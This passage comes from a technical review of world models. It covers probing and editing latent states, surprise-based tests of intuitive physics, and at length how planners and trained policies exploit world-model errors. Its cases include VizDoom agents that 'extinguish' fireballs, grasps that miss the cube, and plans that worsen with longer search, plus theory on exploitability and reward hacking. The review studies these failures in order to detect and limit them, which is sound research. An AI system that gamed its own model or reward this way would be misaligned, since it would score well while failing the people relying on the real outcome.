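The probe now reads exactly δ metres more, but this would happen with any w, even a random one, because w · w / ‖w‖² = 1. The new reading therefore doesn't show that the edit worked. The evidence has to come from what the model predicts next. If the edit raises a stationary ball from 1 metre to 2 metres above the floor, the ball should take 0.64 seconds to land instead of 0.45, and its colour and the rest of the scene should stay the same.

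Alam's experiment is circular because the same layer-5 probe supplied the direction for the edits and produced the judgment used to measure their effect. Adding that direction to VideoMAE's internal states made the judgment "impossible" for every test video, and subtracting it made every judgment "possible". Edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect because they come after the layer the probe reads, so this result doesn't support Alam's interpretation that the physics is localised at layer 5 and earlier. The edits at layers 0 to 4 do show that the change passes forward through the network, but they don't show that the model expects a different future.

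Joseph and colleagues found that moving V-JEPA 2's state along one probe direction hardly changed the decoded direction of motion, which stayed more than 80° from the target. Moving the state along all the probe directions they had found brought the error below 0.5°. The direction of motion is spread over roughly 40 to 50 dimensions at the transition, so an edit along one probe direction can fail even when the model represents the quantity. This experiment, too, measured the decoded direction of motion and not a predicted future.

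In another test, suppressing the attention that links nearby patches and frames in the transition layers reduced the fit for motion direction (R²) from 0.97 to as low as 0.14 and accuracy on impossible events from 78% to 62%. Accuracy at classifying still images barely changed (33.7% to 33.1%). This is good evidence that the local attention computes information about motion, but it doesn't show how the model later uses that information.

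### Letting the edited model run

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested the imagined future directly. They trained a recurrent model with a 192-dimensional hidden state on two discs that move and collide in a box. The test runs as follows:

1. Run the model on a recorded history up to a chosen moment.
2. Request a change in one disc's velocity along one axis.
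3. Compute a patch from the current physical state and the request, and add it to the hidden state once.
4. Let the model run for 12 steps without new observations, and compare the result with a simulator in which that disc's velocity really changed.

The patch combines four fixed directions, which Liu and Chen took from differences between the hidden states of ordinary and altered runs, not from a probe. Velocity edits produced the intended trajectories and passed checks against no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. The result met their preregistered standard for replication, which required success in two of three newly trained models.

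Position edits failed the specificity checks, even though position is usually the easiest thing to decode. Even the positive result covers an easy case, since the model received numbers instead of images and had seen sudden velocity changes in training.

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test of whether an edit could repair a wrong prediction and whether the repair would last. They used three image-based world models, DreamerV3, the diffusion model DIAMOND and the transformer-based STORM. They gave each model some real frames, let it make four predictions on its own, applied one edit, and ran it for eight more steps. They also ran an unedited copy with the same actions and random noise.

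Two of the ten editing methods used probes directly. For comparison, Yao and colleagues replaced the model's internal activation with the one it computes from the real image, which is possible only when the right answer is known. The table shows the average gain over the eight later steps, in percentage points. Each task has its own accuracy measure, so only rows for the same task are comparable.

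| Model and task | Inverted probe | Normalised probe | Activation from the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Crafter | +0.19 | +0.32 | +1.24 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | −0.03 | +0.54 | +0.92 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | −0.07 | +0.18 | +1.20 |
| DIAMOND, Crafter | +0.21 | −1.06 | +10.76 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | −0.13 | +0.02 | +9.01 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | +0.02 | +2.25 | +4.14 |
| STORM, Crafter | +2.06 | +1.44 | +3.62 |
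| STORM, Cartpole | +0.02 | +0.21 | +8.90 |
| STORM, CoinRun | −0.05 | +0.44 | +3.35 |

The last column shows that a lasting correction was possible in every case, but the probe-based edits mostly failed to produce one. This doesn't prove that the models make no use of the information the probes decode, because Yao and colleagues also limited the size of the edits, and edits that worked on validation data often failed on new episodes. A different method, trained directly to improve the edited prediction, beat the reference once, on Cartpole in DreamerV3 (+3.22).

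Even good corrections can fade. In an example from CoinRun, a platform game, the reference edit raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, the edited copy's accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for the unedited copy.

Yao and colleagues reset one part of the state at a time to trace how the corrections persisted. In DreamerV3, the edit changed the prior for z, and its effect persisted through the recurrent memory h. In DIAMOND, the effect persisted through the newest generated frame, and in STORM through both kinds of state. An inspector who monitors only z in DreamerV3 could therefore miss an error that has already entered h.

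An inspector can also vary the action slightly and measure how much the predicted state changes. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* (2026) found that LeWorldModel captured part of the environment's action structure, depending on the size of the action change and the measure used. The paper notes that its comparison ignores the sign of the response, so a model in which every action had exactly the opposite effect would count as a perfect match.

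### Searching for features without labels

A probe finds only quantities that the inspector thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features without labels. It expands the latent state into a much longer vector, forces most entries to zero, and learns to rebuild the original state from the few that remain:

```
f = keep the k largest entries of (A z + b)
ẑ = D f
```

*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated features, which the sparse code can separate. An inspector then looks at the situations that activate each entry in the code and names it, for example "pedestrian on the left".

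*Driving the Wrong Way* applies the method to an end-to-end driving model, but there seems to be little comparable work on action-conditioned world models. A named feature would need the same test as a probe, in which the inspector switches it off once, lets the model run, and checks whether the pedestrian disappears from the predicted future. Joseph and colleagues' results also suggest that some physical quantities won't have their own entry, because V-JEPA 2 represents direction with many units that each respond to a range of angles.

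### Is the model surprised by the impossible?

Developmental psychologists infer what infants expect from their reactions to impossible events. The equivalent for a world model is to measure its prediction error:

```
surprise = distance( pred(past, action), enc(what happened) )
```

Unlike a probe, the test needs no extra training and uses the model's own predictor. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applied the test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. Given pairs of one possible and one impossible video, the model identified the impossible one 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark and 62% of the time on the InfLevel benchmark. Even a model trained on one week of video did better than chance.

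Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel by teleporting objects partway through an episode or abruptly changing their colour. Teleporting raised the error significantly in all three environments (p < 0.01). The colour change had a weaker, non-significant effect. They conclude that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

But teleporting is an easy test. A model that always predicted no change would also have a large error when an object jumped across the screen, even though it captures no physics beyond the fact that things usually stay where they are.

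Hristov and colleagues designed a harder test, in which the same movement is possible in one scene and impossible in another. A sphere falls towards a platform that is either solid or has an opening:

| | Sphere stops at platform height | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

The experiment used 256 rendered versions of each case. On average, V-JEPA 2 had a higher error when the sphere stopped than when it kept falling, both over the opening and over the solid platform. This is the right result for the opening, where the sphere should fall, but the wrong one for the platform, where it should land. A test that used only the opening would have made the model appear to account for support.

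They also set an alarm threshold on 24 separate configurations. In the new scenes, it flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible, including every sphere that landed normally on the platform. This is compatible with V-JEPA's 98%, because choosing the stranger of two matched videos is much easier than applying one threshold to all scenes. A robot that stops whenever its surprise exceeds a limit needs a single threshold that works across scenes.

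Prediction error also depends on things that have nothing to do with physical laws. In videos of real interactions between simulated objects, a frozen frame gave V-JEPA 2 a higher average error than the original moving clip. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. (The encoder saw the whole clip in this experiment, including the frames it had to predict, so the result may not carry over to ordinary forecasting.)

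The action-conditioned models responded to actions. When Hristov and colleagues kept the real outcome but gave LeWorldModel the opposite of the agent's actual action, its error rose in both TwoRoom and PushT, and so did DINO-WM's. But in one PushT comparison, a colour change raised DINO-WM's error by 0.050, while a wrong action raised it by only 0.003, although the two changes altered the pixels by a similar amount.

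LeWorldModel was also sensitive to colour. In 233 of 256 episodes, painting the block in the agent's blue produced a larger error than painting it orange, so the earlier finding that colour changes had no significant effect evidently depends on the colours and the comparison used. A surprise score is useful for finding frames to look at, but a high score alone isn't evidence that anything impossible happened.

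### Good predictions from the wrong rules

A model can predict its data well without learning the rules that produced them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist. Many routes also failed when the researchers forced detours.

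The researchers also tested the models' implicit map without drawing it. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, while routes that end in different places should differ in at least one. The models often failed these tests. The same check works for the maze robot. If two sequences of turns lead to the same spot and heading and reveal the same things about the maze, the world model should predict the same futures after both.

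Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used an *inductive bias probe*. They finetune a model on small new datasets and look at how it generalises, because a model that has learned the right state should treat situations with the same state alike. One of their models predicted planetary orbits accurately. They finetuned it to output the force on a planet, which under Newton's law is

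```
F = G m₁ m₂ / r²
```

and then searched for the formula that best described its answers. The result was not Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

One reply is that a model doesn't need the force law to predict an orbit. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model that fits an ellipse to past positions can forecast the next position very well. Finetuning also tests what a model learns easily from a few examples, so a failure doesn't prove that the information is missing.

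*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also responds to this failure by training such transformers differently. The models learned to predict continuous coordinates from noisy histories. With a long history, they learned to fit ellipses, but when they could attend only to the most recent steps, they developed representations of the force. The failure therefore depends at least partly on the training setup.

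Joseph and colleagues' results on video fit the view that these networks learn separate shortcuts. In V-JEPA 2, the directions that encode motion and those that separate possible from impossible events overlap no more than random ones would, whereas a physics engine would use the same velocity to represent motion and to determine whether an event is possible.

Relying on a fitted ellipse is harder to defend in a model that has to respond to actions. If a spacecraft fires its engine, it leaves the ellipse that fits its past positions, and the model needs something like the force law to predict where it will go.

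## How do planners and policies exploit what the model got wrong?

Planning and policy training both search for the actions with the best predicted outcome. If a world model of a maze wrongly includes a gap in a wall, and the gap leads to the exit, the search will tend to find it. *Model exploitation* means choosing behaviour that scores well in the world model because of the model's errors but does worse in reality. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of agents that teleport through the walls of a simulated maze.

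Suppose the exit is 40 steps away by the real route and 15 steps away through the false gap. With a reward of 1 at the exit and γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Behaviour | Imagined return | Real return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded driver's route | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The trained policy's route, through the false gap | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |

The basic way to detect exploitation is to compare imagined return with real return. Replaying only the driver's episodes will not reveal this model's error, because the driver never drove at that part of the wall.

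A model's errors can also cause harm when no planner or policy exploits them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped under it because it had failed to model the person. The car seems to have just acted on a wrong model, since nothing in their account suggests that a search had picked out the error.

### How a search picks out errors

A planner ranks plans by a predicted value, which has two parts:

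```
predicted(plan) = true(plan) + error(plan)
```

A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model greatly overestimates it, and the predicted value alone doesn't show which. Suppose 300 plans are all worth 0.50, and the model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The winning plan will have a predicted value of about 0.64 on average. With 9,000 plans, it will be about 0.69. The model is unbiased across all the plans, but it overestimates the chosen one by nearly 40% in the larger search, and the overestimate grows as more plans are searched. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

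The overestimate is harmless in this example because the plans are equally good. When plans differ in quality, the planner may choose a bad plan over a good one because the model overestimates the bad plan by more.

Policy training selects model errors more gradually than planning does. Each update makes actions with a high predicted return more likely, including those whose predicted return is high because of an error, and later updates build on them. The exploit is stored in the policy's weights and carries over from one situation to the next, whereas a planner redoes its search at every decision.

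When an error lowers the predicted return, the policy learns to avoid the situations where the error occurs. If the model predicts that an open door is closed, for example, the robot stays away from it. The robot then does worse than it could, and because it never tries the door, it never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

### Why random error does less harm

Errors that vary randomly between rollouts mostly average out. If a policy's predicted return has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over 100 rollouts reduces the noise to 0.1. The false gap in the wall appears in every rollout, so averaging doesn't reduce the error it causes.

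*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about how reward errors affect REINFORCE, a basic training method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. Reward noise that averages zero leaves the expected update unchanged and adds some variance, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. A systematic error can push the update in a wrong direction however many rollouts are used, but only if the error differs between behaviours. For example, a policy learns to stand next to a certain door if the error adds 0.2 to rewards only there, but adding 0.2 to every reward in rollouts of equal length doesn't change their ranking.

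A trained network's weights are fixed, so most of its errors recur whenever it is given the same state and action, even though they may look random when plotted over many states. A planner's search can therefore return to them.

Random error can still ruin a plan. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Half of the 12 numbers describing the state, such as a colour, are irrelevant to the task. They added fresh random noise to a perfect model's predictions at every step. The planner succeeded 97% of the time when the noise affected only the irrelevant numbers, but 37% of the time when most of it affected the relevant ones, although the two models' total prediction errors were within 1% of each other. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, compared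 with −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to plan with, even before accounting for how the search selects for errors.

### Away from the training data

The search is also likely to go where the errors are larger, because the model is most accurate in situations like those it was trained on and nothing in the planner's objective keeps the search near them. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that optimising actions can favour out-of-distribution inputs for which the predictions are wrongly optimistic. *Back on Track* (2026), which uses a planner to correct a robot's existing policy, explains that the candidate actions have to be varied enough to include a correction, but that implausible ones push the world model off its training data and produce errors the planner can exploit.

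For a policy, the drift continues throughout training because the current policy generates the imagined data. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. Dreamer 4 is exposed to this problem because its policy can move away from the model's training data while the model stays frozen.

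### More search, worse plans

If this account is right, a longer search should sometimes produce a worse plan. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* with a common planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM). In each round, CEM samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost (here, the predicted distance to the goal), and fits a distribution to them from which it samples the next 300. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the final distribution as its plan. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round, always from the original starting point.

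In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM as the world model, the success rate on 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse.

They also measured how much of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 10 rounds the answer was 85% on average, and after 20 rounds it was 44%. If the errors are unrelated to the true costs, this share is

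```
share = V_true / (V_true + V_error)
```

where V_true is the variance of the true costs among the candidates and V_error is the variance of the errors. A share of 44% means that the errors vary more than the true costs do, so the planner is selecting mostly on error. One likely reason is that the early rounds remove the clearly bad plans. The remaining candidates are then close in true cost, and the errors decide between them.

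Tian and colleagues define the *adversarial rate* as the proportion of problems that some round solved but the final plan fails. It was 52% on Wall. This probably overstates the effect of exploitation, because a problem counts as solved if any one of 30 plans succeeds, and some of those successes may be luck. Even the best round's plans failed about a third of the problems that some round solved. The fall in success from 56% to 39% is a more conservative measure, but still a large drop.

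The effect also depends heavily on the task. The tests covered 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Some used a second planner, MPPI, which weights candidates by their predicted cost instead of keeping a fixed number of them. The adversarial rate was between 14% and 68% in seven combinations and at most 8% in the other six, including zero for DINO-WM on PushT and PointMaze.

On Wall, the planner exploited an error in the training data, which complicates the idea that exploitation happens only away from the data. In the released training data, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, with a normal validation loss, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent's position. The failing plans use actions that are too large, and the planner exploited the error partly by using actions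 larger than any in the data. When Tian and colleagues finetuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell to 5% and success rose to 82%.

On OGBench-Cube, only 3% of planned actions were outside the range of the training data. Forcing every action into that range left the adversarial rate at 16%. Evidently, the model can mispredict a sequence of actions even when each action is within that range.

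### VizDoom: fireballs that never form

This kind of exploitation has occurred since the current style of world model began. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. In the scenario they used, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent moves left or right to avoid them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

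They first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame into a vector z of 64 numbers. A recurrent network with a memory h then learned to predict a distribution over the next z and whether the agent was about to die. The controller was a single linear layer with 1,088 parameters that turned z and the recurrent network's internal state into a movement.

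The controller trained only in games generated by the model, called dreams. An evolutionary algorithm tested 64 controllers at a time, scored each by its average survival time over 16 of these games, and used the scores to generate the next set.

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs in some dreamed games. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. The agent's movements can't prevent or extinguish fireballs in the real game.

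Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the model. The model only approximates the game, so some of its trajectories break the game's rules. The controller also received the model's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. The algorithm could therefore search for movements that produced hidden states in which fireballs don't appear. The training data also contained relatively little of what a skilled agent meets later in a game, because they were recorded from a random agent, which survives about 210 steps on average.

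To counter this, they made the dream more random. The recurrent network predicts the next z as a mixture of five bell curves, which can represent distinct events such as a monster shooting or not shooting. The *temperature*, τ, controls how often the program samples the less likely ones. Suppose the network gives a new fireball a 10% chance at some step. At τ = 1, the fireball appears 10% of the time. The chance drops to 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1, and rises to 16% at τ = 1.3.

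For each temperature, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller in the dream and then ran it in 100 real games. The last column is the difference between the two averages:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game | Dream minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
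| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

At τ = 0.10, the monsters in the dream failed to shoot no matter what the agent did. Nearly every policy got a perfect score there, so the controller had nothing to learn from, and in the real game it did no better than moving at random. This is more a broken environment than an exploited one, because the controller didn't have to search for a way to survive.

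Higher temperatures probably help for two reasons. First, a movement that extinguishes fireballs depends on steering the model's memory precisely. When the program samples more randomly, the same movement works in some dreamed games and fails in others, so its average score drops and the search gains less from exploiting the error. Second, the dream at τ = 1.15 was harder than the real game, with less predictable fireballs, so a policy that could survive it had more skill than the real game required.

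At τ = 1.30 the dream became too hard. Fireballs moved so erratically that an agent could die through bad luck alone, which made good policies difficult to tell from bad ones. The resulting policy only just passed the threshold of 750, although its results varied much less from game to game.

These numbers also show the limits of the gap as a diagnostic. The best policy wasn't the one with the smallest gap. A gap near zero, or below it, doesn't rule out exploitation either, since a dream that is too hard lowers the imagined score and an exploit raises it, and the two can cancel. Ha and Schmidhuber treat the temperature as a setting to tune, and the scores that single out 1.15 come from the real game. A developer who can't run real trials would not know which temperature to choose. (The conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), confirms that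 they used the real game only to collect the random recordings and to test the finished agents.)

### Grasps that miss the cube

Sommer and Schilling found a similar exploit in a current decoder-free model. Their learned planner, RP1, starts with an all-zero plan and improves it in eight steps. At each step it rolls the plan out in the frozen world model, estimates how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and computes how that estimate would change if each action changed slightly. A small network uses this information to revise the plan.

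The network was trained by passing gradients back through the world model, without interacting with the environment. This training rewards any change that lowers the predicted distance, including changes that lower it only because the model is wrong. To guard against this, every action was kept within 2.5 standard deviations of the recorded ones.

The error was found by examining RP1's failed episodes on OGBench-Cube. In LeWorldModel's predictions, the cube "magically" attached to the arm even when the grasp had missed it. A better search would not help, because the model gives a missed grasp the same reward as a successful one. It might even make things worse if plans with missed grasps are otherwise shorter or simpler.

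Sommer and Schilling don't establish why the model learned this. A plausible explanation is that it was trained on expert demonstrations, which carry the risk, mentioned earlier, of showing mostly successes. RP1's plans didn't have to line the gripper up as carefully as the expert did, so they would produce misses that the recordings hardly contain.

To correct the model, Sommer and Schilling used a version of Dyna, an old reinforcement-learning scheme that alternates between real experience and imagined practice:

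1. Run the trained planner in the environment and record 3,600 episodes, including its failures.
2. Mix them in equal parts with the original expert data.
3. Finetune the world model on the mixture, with a penalty that keeps its embeddings close to the old ones.
4. Train the planner again in the finetuned model.

They did the same with PLDM, another latent world model. The results for goals 25 steps away were:

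| World model | Success before | Success after | Rescaled score before | Rescaled score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The paper labels the rescaled score "hard", but it comes from the same episodes as the raw success rate. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of them, so the rescaling counts only the improvement over doing nothing:

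```
rescaled = (success − 56) / (100 − 56)
```

The planner's failure rate fell from 7.3% to 5.0% with LeWorldModel and from 14.7% to 6.7% with PLDM. Each planner's score covers 150 test episodes, so the LeWorldModel gain is three or four episodes, which is weak evidence by itself. The PLDM gain is about 12 episodes.

Sommer and Schilling also report that the false grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel, though they give no count. They describe these grasps only for LeWorldModel, so the larger gain with PLDM may come from correcting other errors. Some of that gain may come simply from having more data, since they don't compare against finetuning on the same number of episodes from another source.

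The number of finetuning rounds needed is unclear. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds with each model and reported whichever did better on separate validation tasks. For PLDM this was the second round, with 90.3% against 83.3% for the first. For LeWorldModel it was the first, and the second brought no improvement. Retraining produces a new planner, which may find errors in the corrected model that the old planner never reached. Sommer and Schilling say that finetuning reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that characterising when it recurs is still an open problem. Bhamidipaty and colleagues regard exploitation as essentially unavoidable in an imperfect model, citing the theory in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

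### Inspecting the behaviour that the search chose

In all these cases, an open-loop prediction with recorded actions would have been a poor test, because a model's errors can sit in places that only an optimised policy visits. An inspector therefore has to look at rollouts of the policy or planner that will actually be used, and compare them with reality:

1. Pick starting points from which both the model and the real environment can begin.
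2. Run the optimised policy in the model for a fixed number of steps and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Run it in the real environment from the same points, for the same number of steps, and add up the actual rewards.
4. Repeat both runs with a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour.

If both policies have a large gap, the model is probably poor in general. If only the optimised policy has one, the search may have selected for the model's errors. The direction of the gap helps to distinguish selection from unfamiliarity, because unfamiliar states should produce errors in both directions, whereas selection favours errors that make the imagined return too high. The sums should leave out the critic's estimate of the return after the last step, or the critic's errors will also affect the gap.

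*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows what the gap consists of. Its theorem concerns the safety costs of a team of agents, but the same algebra works for rewards:

```
imagined return − real return =
  average over real runs of  Σₜ γᵗ [ (r̂ₜ − rₜ) + γ ( V̂(ŝₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ₊₁) ) ]
```

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, ŝ is the predicted next state, s is the real one, and V̂ is the return the model predicts for the rest of the rollout. The first term is the error in the current reward. The second is the change in predicted future return caused by the error in the next state. In the maze, every term is zero except those at the false gap, where the model puts the robot on the far side of the wall but the real robot hasn't moved.

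The formula is exact, and it averages over the states that the real system visits under this policy. A low prediction error on the recorded driver's states is therefore weak evidence that the trained policy's gap is small, unless the driver and the policy visit similar states.

Benchmarks that let the agent replan can hide the gap. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and then allows a second plan. CEM's first plan solved 54% of the problems, and the second brought the total to 88%. That total is a fair measure of the whole system's performance, but it doesn't show how often a single plan failed.

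Inspecting the imagined rollout alone is much less reliable than also running the plan in reality. Tian and colleagues tried to identify failing plans from the model's own predictions, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on OGBench-Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.63. The planner had already optimised every plan so that its predicted outcome appeared to reach the goal, so the predicted final states of good and bad plans looked equally ordinary.

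The model's error usually occurs partway through a rollout, where a person may still catch it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate this with two imagined routes to the same goal, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three by cutting through a wall. People may pick the shorter route if asked which does the task better, but should reject it if asked which is more realistic. An inspector should therefore check whether each transition is possible before considering whether the rollout succeeded.

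Starting from real failures, as Sommer and Schilling did, narrows the search to the first wrong step in each failed plan, but it can miss exploits in episodes that count as successes. On OGBench-Cube, where doing nothing succeeds 56% of the time, an arm that misses the cube and leaves it in place may still pass. It therefore makes sense to check a sample of the successful episodes for false grasps too.

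## How much model error can a planner tolerate, and what limits the damage?

A model can be wrong about a great deal and still lead a planner to the best plan, as long as it ranks the plans in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, defines exploitation in these terms. A world model is *exploitable* if it ranks some pair of policies, π and π′, in the opposite order to reality:

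```
J_real(π) > J_real(π′)    and    J_model(π′) > J_model(π)
```

Here J is the expected return. In the maze with the false gap, π is the driver's route, which has a return of 0.67, both real and imagined. The route through the gap, π′, has an imagined return of 0.86 but a real return of 0.

A model that understates every return by 30% isn't exploitable under this definition, because it doesn't change how the policies rank. Some errors in the dynamics are harmless for the same reason. In one of the paper's three-state examples, the model replaces each transition with a jump to a random state 30% of the time, but it still correctly ranks all the policies in a one-parameter family.

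### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

Harmless errors of this kind all but disappear once the policy can vary freely. A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. Changing them slightly changes both the real and the imagined return, and the gradient of each return gives the direction in which it rises fastest. Suppose the gradients for two of these probabilities are

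```
real return:      (1, 0)
imagined return:  (1, 1)
```

A small step in the direction (1, −2) raises the real return and lowers the imagined return, with changes proportional to 1 and 1 − 2 = −1. The policy one step forward therefore has a higher real return but a lower imagined return than the policy one step back, which makes them an inverted pair.

A direction like this exists wherever the two gradients don't point exactly the same way. The paper proves that if they point the same way at every policy, the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does. The proof uses the fact that, in a finite environment, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's probabilities, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

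The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a small region in which all the probabilities can vary. Sets of nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies contain such regions, so the theorem still applies when the search is limited to them.

A wrong model does not necessarily misrank a short list of fixed policies. For the related problem of *reward hacking*, where the reward function is wrong instead of the dynamics, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that a finite list of policies nearly always allows a wrong reward function that never reverses the true ranking. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the same guarantee for world models, but the guarantee fails there only because every possible model ranks the three policies correctly, so no model with a different ranking exists. Choosing among five finished policies can therefore be much safer than training a new one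 in the model.

### A tolerance and a safe horizon

Two policies one small step apart may differ very little in return, and few developers would care if the model ranked them in the wrong order. The paper therefore defines a relaxed version of exploitability. A model is *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies π and π′, the true return of π is more than ε higher than that of π′, while the return the model predicts for π′ is more than ε higher than the one it predicts for π.

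Whether that can happen depends on the size of the model's errors, which the paper measures by δ, the largest total variation distance over all states and actions. For one state and action, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each next state. If a door really opens 70% of the time and the model predicts 69%, the distance is 0.01.

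With rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon h = 1/(1−γ), a result that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024 limits how far any policy's imagined return can be from its real return:

```
B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1) δ)
```

To invert a pair by more than ε on both sides, the model has to misjudge the two policies by more than 2ε in total. It can misjudge each by at most B, so no such pair exists if B ≤ ε. Solving for h gives the *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon with this guarantee:

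```
H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2
```

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H = (2 + √400) / 2 = 11.

The bound is tight, meaning that some environments reach it. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls, and nothing after that. One gait never causes a fall and the other has a 1% chance of causing one at each step, but the model confuses the two. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe gait returns 11 and the risky one 10, so the mistake reduces the return by 1. At an effective horizon of 333, the safe gait returns 333 and the risky one 77, so the same error of one percentage point per step reduces the return by more than three quarters.

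The formula can also be turned around to find the largest tolerable error, δ = ε / ((h − 1)(h − ε)):

| Discount γ | Effective horizon | Largest δ for ε = 1 | Largest δ for ε = a tenth of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 0.997 (Dreamer 4) | 333 | 0.000009 | 0.0003 |

The paper's rule of thumb is that a horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe, where ε is the tolerance and δ is the model error. For a fixed ε, a horizon ten times as long requires an error about a hundred times smaller. If ε is a fixed share of the maximum return, the permitted error shrinks only about tenfold.

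The last column is more useful for Dreamer 4, whose Minecraft tasks have sparse rewards of 0 or 1. A success may be worth only about 1 in total, so a tolerance of 1 could allow a plan that fails completely. A rough calculation for a task with a single reward of 1 gives a similar result to the table. An error of δ can change the expected remaining return by at most δ per step, or about 333δ over the effective horizon, so the change stays below 0.1 if δ is below 0.0003.

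### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem proves that an inverted pair exists, but not that a planner or a training run will find it. The safe horizon is also a worst case, so a model with δ = 0.01 might be safe far beyond 11 steps if its errors don't affect the reward.

Other assumptions behind these results are more favourable than real conditions. The results cover environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can observe the full state. They also assume that the model and the real environment have the same reward function, but Dreamer 4's reward head is learned and has its own errors.

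For a video model, δ is hard to define usefully. If the real next frame is certain and the model predicts one that is slightly too bright, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so the distance between them is 1. An inspector would first have to reduce the frames to what matters for the task, such as where the objects are.

Even with a suitable set of states, sampled rollouts estimate the average error, whereas δ is the largest error. If a maze has 10,000 state-action pairs and the model predicts all of them correctly except the false gap, the average error is 0.0001 and nearly every sampled rollout is perfect, but δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only 2. Showing with 95% confidence that even the *average* error rate is below 0.000009 would take about 330,000 sampled transitions with no mistakes.

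Inspecting a large model is unlikely to establish a δ this small for every state and action, so developers try to keep the policy away from the model's errors or to correct those errors.

### Shorter rollouts and shorter horizons

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts imagined rollouts from states the agent actually visited and stops them after a few steps. This limits how far errors can compound within one rollout. Dreamer 4 also starts its imagined rollouts from recorded situations.

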